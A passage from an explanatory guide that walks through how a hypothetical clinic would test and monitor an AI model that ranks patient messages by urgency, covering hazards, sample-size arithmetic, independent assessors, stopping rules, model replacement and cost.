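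A model's overall accuracy can hide the urgent messages it misses. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) compares several models on complaints that GPT-4 wrote in the style of emergency patients. One model was 96% accurate but found only 59% of the urgent complaints. A simpler model was 81% accurate but found 87% of them.

The word "urgent" also needs a definition. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) say they know of no accepted standard for urgency outside emergency medicine, and note that clinicians' idea of it varies with their specialty, experience and location. The clinic defines a message as urgent if a doctor who reads it with the patient's record would want someone to contact the patient within 24 hours. Two doctors then apply this definition separately to the same 200 messages. If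 they often disagree, the clinic has to reword the definition before testing anything.

An assistant could satisfy the main claim by ranking every message as urgent. The clinic therefore adds a second claim, that the assistant ranks no more than one in five of the other messages as urgent. This limit is generous, allowing up to 76 false alarms a day, because a false alarm takes only a minute of a nurse's time, while a missed urgent message could lead to a patient's death. The Southern California group similarly set its tool to allow more false alarms for the most serious messages.

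### Listing the hazards

The clinic's analysts go through everything the assistant does and ask how it could hurt a patient. Their list includes these hazards:

- A patient asks for a repeat prescription and mentions chest pain only in the last line.
- New messages keep pushing an old one to the bottom of the list. Gatto and colleagues warn of this, and note that some health systems require an answer within 72 hours however minor the question.
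- The assistant misses more urgent messages from one group, such as older patients.
- Nurses come to trust the ranking and only skim the routine part.
- The assistant stops working on a Friday evening.

Singapore AISI recommends identifying failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and retesting until they no longer occur. For the clinic, these failures include ranking a message about chest pain or a suicide plan as routine. Where no absolute limit is obvious, Singapore AISI suggests comparing the system with, for example, an earlier version or people doing the same job. The clinic could compare the assistant's false alarms with those of its nurses.

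### Assigning the claims and setting the gates

The clinic assigns each claim to the testing mode that can support it. It can use theoretical analysis for the sinking message. A programmer writes a rule that moves any message to the top of the list after 48 hours, and a verifier proves that the sorting code always follows it, whatever ranking the assistant gives. Process review has to show that the clinic is running the version it tested. Laboratory evaluation can try each known hazard many times, and shadow mode can measure how often the assistant misses urgent messages from real patients. Only a trial in which nurses use the ranking can show whether they start to skim.

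The order depends on who could get hurt, so the proof and the process review come first, followed by the laboratory evaluation, shadow mode and a randomised trial. A gate separates each stage from the next, and the clinic needs stated results to pass it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a similar sequence of six stages for AI that helps choose heart drugs. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* adds that a pilot should start with human approval of each action, limited privileges and a tested fallback. The clinic's fallback is a button that returns the inbox to order of arrival.

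For the laboratory gate, the clinic uses 1,000 urgent messages from its archive, after removing anything that staff later added to the patients' records. It also writes 30 variations on each hazard. The system fails the gate if it misses any of them.

Testing on real messages matters here because a model may well sort its own writing more accurately than a worried patient's. *Clinical Communication Processing* reports that one system sorted patients' messages with 99.7% accuracy and caught every emergency, but GPT-4o had written the messages, and nobody had tried the system on real ones. In another of its studies, GPT-4o-mini wrote messages from women recovering from caesarean sections and then, without further training, sorted a test set of them with 98% accuracy.

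In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested six models on real questions from a medical website. The best scored 0.475 on a 0-to-1 scale that weights every category equally. The models and categories differ from those in the other studies, so invented messages can't account for the whole gap. The test set also had only 26 emergencies, so a model that caught all of them could still miss as many as 11% of emergencies overall.

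### Setting the sample sizes

Showing that the system misses no more than 1 in 1,000 urgent messages, at 95% confidence, requires 2,995 urgent messages without a miss, by the rule for runs without failures. At 20 a day, shadow mode takes about 150 days. This is a minimum, because a second message about the same illness adds little and shouldn't count. Hospitals have run such tests for this long. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run that covered 1,052 admissions.

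The clinic should also work out how likely a good assistant is to pass. An assistant that misses 1 urgent message in 10,000 is ten times better than the claim requires, but it still has a 26% chance of missing at least one in a test of 2,995. If the plan allowed one miss in a test of 4,740 messages, the same assistant would pass 92% of the time, but shadow mode would take 237 days. The clinic chooses the shorter test and accepts that it may have to repeat the test.

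The limit is also an average across all patients. If patients over 80 send a tenth of the urgent messages, they will send about 300 in 150 days, which supports a limit of only 1 in 100 for that group.

A system that passes could still plausibly miss an urgent message later. If the clinic had no prior view of the miss rate, the chance of getting through the next month's 600 urgent messages without a miss would be 2,996/3,596, or about 83%. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case versions of this kind of forecast for assessors who can only partly state their prior beliefs.

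The randomised trial has a different purpose, which is to rule out a serious increase in harm. Suppose 2% of patients who write to the clinic have an unplanned hospital admission within two weeks, and the clinic wants to exclude a rise of one percentage point. The number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

where p is 0.02 and d is 0.01. This gives about 3,080. The 1.96 keeps the chance of passing an assistant that does raise admissions by a full point to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives an assistant that makes no difference an 80% chance of passing. If 100 patients a day join, the clinic can recruit both groups in about two months.

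A one-point rise would mean 50% more admissions, so this is a weak guarantee. An assistant that raised the rate by half a point would still pass about a quarter of the time. Ruling out a half-point rise would take about 12,300 patients in each group.

The calculation treats patients as independent, but in a shared inbox, moving one message up moves another down. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to match how participants affect one another. The clinic could assign whole weeks to the assistant or to the old order, but if each week brought 100 patients into the trial and outcomes within a week had a correlation of only 0.01, the trial would need twice as many patients. The clinic instead gives each group its own inbox, and every nurse spends half of each shift on each inbox.

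### Keeping the assessors separate

In the clinic's first draft, a panel of three of its doctors writes a guideline on which symptoms are urgent, and the clinic bases the assistant's instructions on it. The same panel also labels the test messages and then judges the assistant's rankings, which is a serious flaw.

Suppose the guideline treats a headache as routine unless the patient has hit their head. A headache with blurred vision soon after childbirth can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, which can kill. If 30 new mothers report these symptoms during shadow mode, the assistant follows the guideline and ranks all 30 messages as routine. The panel also follows the guideline, so it marks all 30 rankings as correct. The record shows 2,995 urgent messages and no misses, but the true miss rate is 30 in 3,025, about ten times the limit. The laboratory evaluation would not have revealed this either,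 because the panel also labelled the messages used there.

Published research can have the same weakness. Zhou and Li wrote their own guideline and refined it over six rounds. They then set the correct labels for the 300 test messages by reviewing labels that a language model had proposed. They changed 38% of the proposed labels, so the human check mattered, but any mistake in the guideline would affect both the labels and every score based on them.

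To fix the plan, the clinic leaves the guideline with the panel and gives the other two jobs to other people. Two doctors from a different clinic label the messages. They know the 24-hour definition but haven't seen the guideline or the assistant's rankings. A message counts as urgent if either doctor labels it urgent.

The clinic also adds two checks that don't depend on anyone's labels. The first follows Gatto and colleagues, who infer urgency from what clinicians told the patient to do. The clinic can do the same because its nurses still answer every message during shadow mode. If a nurse sent a patient to hospital, the message was probably urgent. In the second check, another doctor reviews every patient who was admitted within a week of sending a message that the assistant ranked as routine. If a third of the 30 mothers were admitted, this check would find about ten of the misses, even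 if every doctor who labelled the messages had misread them.

Separate assessors need to work to a common standard. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, offers outside evaluators guidance, starting with the objectives of an evaluation and how to choose suitable tests. The clinic still has to give its assessors access to the records and let them report a failure to someone other than the manager who wants to buy the assistant.

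### Stopping rules and retesting

During shadow mode, the first confirmed miss ends the run. In the trial, an outside statistician compares the groups once, halfway through, and stops the trial if the assistant's group has had at least 20 more admissions than the other. If the assistant makes no difference, the chance of stopping the trial this way is less than 1 in 100. The clinic also pauses the trial if a patient dies or suffers serious injury after the assistant ranked their urgent message as routine. Any nurse may press the fallback button without asking.

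After release, somebody has to know which result requires action. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* found that reviews widely recommend monitoring but do not fully specify the thresholds for action, how often to review, or who is responsible. The clinic first considers reading a random sample of 200 routine messages a week. If the miss rate rose to 1 in 100, there would be about 1.4 misses a week among some 2,100 routine messages, and the sample would find one about every seven or eight weeks. If a third of the missed patients end up in hospital, checking all hospital admissions would find one about every two weeks.

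The clinic therefore checks admissions and, if it confirms two misses within 30 days, suspends the assistant. This would happen in about 2% of months at the permitted miss rate, and in 59% at ten times that rate.

Changes to the system require repeating some tests but not others. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* lists changes to models, prompts, knowledge sources, interfaces and permissions as reasons to consider repeating validation. Kapusta and colleagues would also reassess at regular intervals and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk. The clinic's approval lapses after 12 months, or sooner if anyone makes a listed change without the required tests or if nobody has checked the admissions for two weeks.

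### The finished specification

| Claim | Testing mode | Evidence | Pass condition | Assessor | Trigger for retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message moves to the top of the list after 48 hours | Theoretical analysis | Proof about the sorting code | The verifier accepts the proof, and an engineer confirms that the rule matches what the clinic wants | Outside software engineer | A change to the sorting code or inbox software |
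| The clinic runs the version it tested and has reported every test run | Process review | File fingerprints, change log, log of test runs | No mismatches or missing runs | Auditor from outside the clinic | Any change to the system; every 12 months |
| The assistant handles every listed hazard | Laboratory evaluation | 1,000 old urgent messages and 30 variations on each hazard | No misses | Testers from another clinic | A new model, prompt or hazard |
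| It ranks fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent messages as routine | Real-world trial, in shadow mode | 2,995 urgent messages, about 150 days | No misses | Two doctors who have not seen the guideline; another who checks admissions | A new model, prompt or patient group; every 12 months |
| It ranks at most one in five other messages as urgent | Real-world trial, in shadow mode | About 57,000 other messages | The 95% upper limit is below 20% | The same two doctors | The same changes |
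| Its use does not raise admissions by one percentage point | Real-world trial, randomised | 3,080 patients in each group | The confidence interval excludes a one-point rise | Outside statistician | A change in how nurses see or use the list |
| It still works after release | In-service monitoring | Every admission within a week of a routine ranking | Fewer than two confirmed misses in 30 days | A doctor with authority to suspend use | Suspension reopens the laboratory and shadow tests |

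### A failed gate

On day 63 of shadow mode, after about 1,260 urgent messages without a miss, a woman who gave birth nine days earlier sends a message about her stitches and mentions a headache and blurred vision in the last line. The assistant ranks the message as routine, but both outside doctors mark it as urgent. The gate has therefore failed, although the patient is safe because a nurse read her message in order of arrival and phoned her.

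*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends that when evidence contradicts a claim, institutions suspend any use that depends on it, find out how far the problem extends and reconsider past decisions. Nobody is using the assistant's rankings yet, so the clinic has nothing to suspend. But it traces the miss to the guideline, which its nurses also follow, so it searches the past year's messages from new mothers and contacts any whose symptoms the nurses may have treated as routine.

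The manager who wants the assistant suggests three ways to avoid wasting the 63 days. One is to extend the test to 4,740 messages and allow one miss. But the clinic chose the stricter test in advance, and switching now would give a bad assistant a second chance to pass.

Another option is to exclude new mothers from the claim and count everyone else's messages. Sending new mothers' messages straight to a midwife may be a good idea, but the old count can't support the narrower claim, because any system would have a clean record if the patients it failed were excluded.

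The last suggestion, to correct the prompt and keep the 1,260 successes, would count the old version's results as evidence for the new one. A prompt that makes the assistant more alert to headaches might make it less alert to something else. The clinic can still run the new version on the stored messages as a quick laboratory check.

It corrects the guideline and the prompt, adds 30 variations on the new hazard, passes the laboratory gate again and restarts the count. This time there are no misses in 2,995 urgent messages. The failure has delayed the clinic by just over two months, plus the time for the repair.

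### A new model

The assistant then passes the trial and goes into general use. Eight months later, the supplier announces that it will withdraw the underlying model in 60 days and offers a replacement.

The proof about the sorting code still holds, because it never depended on the rankings. The auditor needs an afternoon to record the new fingerprints. The laboratory and shadow tests have to start again, and another 150 days would be too long.

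The clinic kept all 60,000 messages from the successful shadow run, with the doctors' labels and each patient's record as it stood that day, so it can run the new model on them overnight. If the model misses none of the 2,995 urgent messages, the result supports the same limit as before, for patients like those of the previous year. The messages work properly as a test only once. If the new model misses two and the clinic rewrites the prompt until it catches them, a clean result on the same messages will overstate how well the assistant performs.

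The clinic then runs the old and new models side by side for 30 days. If they rank 3% of the 12,000 messages differently, the outside doctors have only 360 to read. Messages that both models get wrong will not be among them, so the admissions check has to continue.

Deciding how much credit the new model deserves for the old one's record is harder. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes work that applies conservative Bayesian inference to a system that replaces an older one in the same surroundings. This method could help if the clinic had good reason, beyond a higher benchmark score from the supplier, to think that the new model was at least as reliable as the old one.

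The plan doesn't require a second randomised trial, because the nurses see the same screen and do the same work. It would require one if the new model ranked far more messages as urgent, since tired nurses might start to ignore the urgent part. If the new model hasn't passed after 60 days, the inbox goes back to order of arrival. A better contract would have given the clinic six months' notice.

### Cost, delay and box-ticking

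This is a lot of work for one clinic. If two doctors each read all 60,000 messages at 30 seconds a message, they would need 1,000 hours between them, which would cost £60,000 at £60 an hour, and the trial would cost more. Some of the work is avoidable. Kapusta and colleagues complain that safety, security and ethics offices often make developers repeat tests and write several versions of the same report, and they propose collecting all the evidence in one argument that every office can use.

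Clinics can also share trial results. Raman and colleagues propose a public database recording which assumptions held in which settings, so the next clinic could test only what is new. They argue that comparing a benchmark with real use takes only a few samples, and that a clinic can sometimes change its procedures so that an assumption no longer needs testing. For example, the software could require a nurse to open every routine message within a day, so the clinic would depend less on the ranking. Sharing has limits, though. A researcher quoted in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* warns that an AI tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. If five clinics pooled their messages, they would finish in 30 days, but each would have only 600 urgent messages of its own, enough for a limit of 1 in 200.

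Delay is the more serious objection, because it can hurt patients too. In Southern California, the time to answer the most serious messages fell from 22 hours to five with the new system. If the invented clinic could expect the same, 3,000 urgent messages would wait 17 hours longer than necessary during 150 days of shadow mode. This estimate is probably too high. The Californian comparison of the old and new systems was not randomized, and the group also set up a central team of clinicians to answer messages, which may account for much of the improvement.

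A clinic that stores old versions of its records can shorten the wait by testing the assistant on last year's messages, as the invented clinic later did with its new model, and then running it in shadow mode for a month. This short live run is still necessary because it shows whether records arrive late or incomplete and how often the assistant encounters patients it can't handle.

Before the assistant has passed every test, the clinic could also let it mark messages as urgent but not as routine. Nurses would read the marked messages first and the rest in order of arrival. If the assistant missed an urgent message, the patient would wait slightly longer than now, but nurses would not have been told that her message was routine. The clinic would get most of the benefit months earlier, and this limited use requires much weaker evidence.

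Critics also say that such plans turn into paperwork, and they have a point. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency* proposes a "Validity Case" that includes a table much like the clinic's, but warns that "a completed template alone provides no assurance". A restriction that appears only in technical documentation may change nothing, so if the assistant isn't meant for children, the software should send children's messages elsewhere.

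The clinic can check for box-ticking by planting mistakes for the doctors to find, as the shop could for its grading program. It can also ask each assessor beforehand to describe a result that would make them fail the assistant. If no system has ever failed a gate, or pass conditions tend to change after the results arrive, the regime probably has little effect on which systems get used.

No one knows whether regimes like this one make patients safer. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in practice. It also reports that there is still no formal guidance for silent trials, the medical name for shadow mode. The University of Adelaide says an international project, CANAIRI, is writing guidance for them.

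### Matching the regime to the stakes

According to UK AISI, the French institute INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to start by identifying the decision the evaluation will inform. A test that could not change that decision can be dropped. For the clinic, the choice of miss rate has the largest effect on the amount of testing, because each tenfold reduction takes ten times as many messages.

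| Highest acceptable miss rate | Misses a year at that rate | Urgent messages needed, with no misses | Shadow mode at this clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 73 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 2,995 | 150 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 | 29,956 | About 4 years |

A limit of 1 in 100 would be reasonable for an assistant that can only move messages up, since a missed patient is hardly worse off than before. A limit of 1 in 1,000 suits one that can also send messages to the routine part, provided a nurse reads them all within three days. If the assistant answered patients itself, with no nurse involved, even seven misses a year might be too many. One clinic can't show by counting misses that an assistant meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. It would have to pool results with many others or restrict the assistant to questions where a mistake does little damage.

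Suppose instead that the clinic wanted an assistant only to sort billing questions. A mistake would be annoying, but a phone call would fix it. The clinic could skip the randomised trial and the long shadow run, and just test the assistant on 100 old messages and read a sample each week. Singapore AISI likewise suggests that small teams start with a focused set of test cases to find early problems before they scale up.

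Some steps take so little effort that even the billing assistant's test plan should keep them. Writing down the claim and the hazards takes a morning, and having someone other than the person who wrote the rules judge the results adds no extra work. Recording the version takes a minute, and without it nobody can tell later which version of the assistant was tested.

### A model with no fixed use

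The developer of a general-purpose model can't begin as the clinic did, because it doesn't know who will use the model or for what. It can instead make claims about what the model is unable to do, such as helping a novice produce a dangerous pathogen, and about how well its safeguards resist attack. UK AISI advises evaluators to decide, based on the purpose of the test, whether to measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in expected use. The clinic needs to measure performance in expected use, but a developer claiming that its model can't do something dangerous needs to measure the model's best possible performance.

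Hazards then include misuse of the model as well as accidents. Sample sizes mean much less, because there is no natural stream of messages to sample from, and the developer can't convert red-team results into a real-world failure rate. The developer also has to use substitute tests for harms that are too dangerous to test directly.

The timing of the gates also depends on the system. At the clinic, nobody is at risk until nurses use the rankings. An AI agent can harm outsiders even during testing, so its first gate has to come before internal use. If the developer then publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, it can't recall them, so stopping rules and expiry dates no longer protect anyone. All the evidence therefore has to be in place before release.

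A developer has to repeat its tests of dangerous abilities when elicitation methods improve, a trigger for retesting that the clinic's plan doesn't have. A claim that a model can't do something may become false without any change to the model, because someone elsewhere has found a better prompt or setup, as OpenAI did for ARC-AGI-3. The retesting has to continue for as long as people can use the model.

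The developer, like the clinic, needs separate assessors and a complete record of test runs. It can also pass its results on, so the clinic does not have to test whether the model understands medical vocabulary or resists common attacks. The 2,995 urgent messages still have to come from the clinic's own patients.
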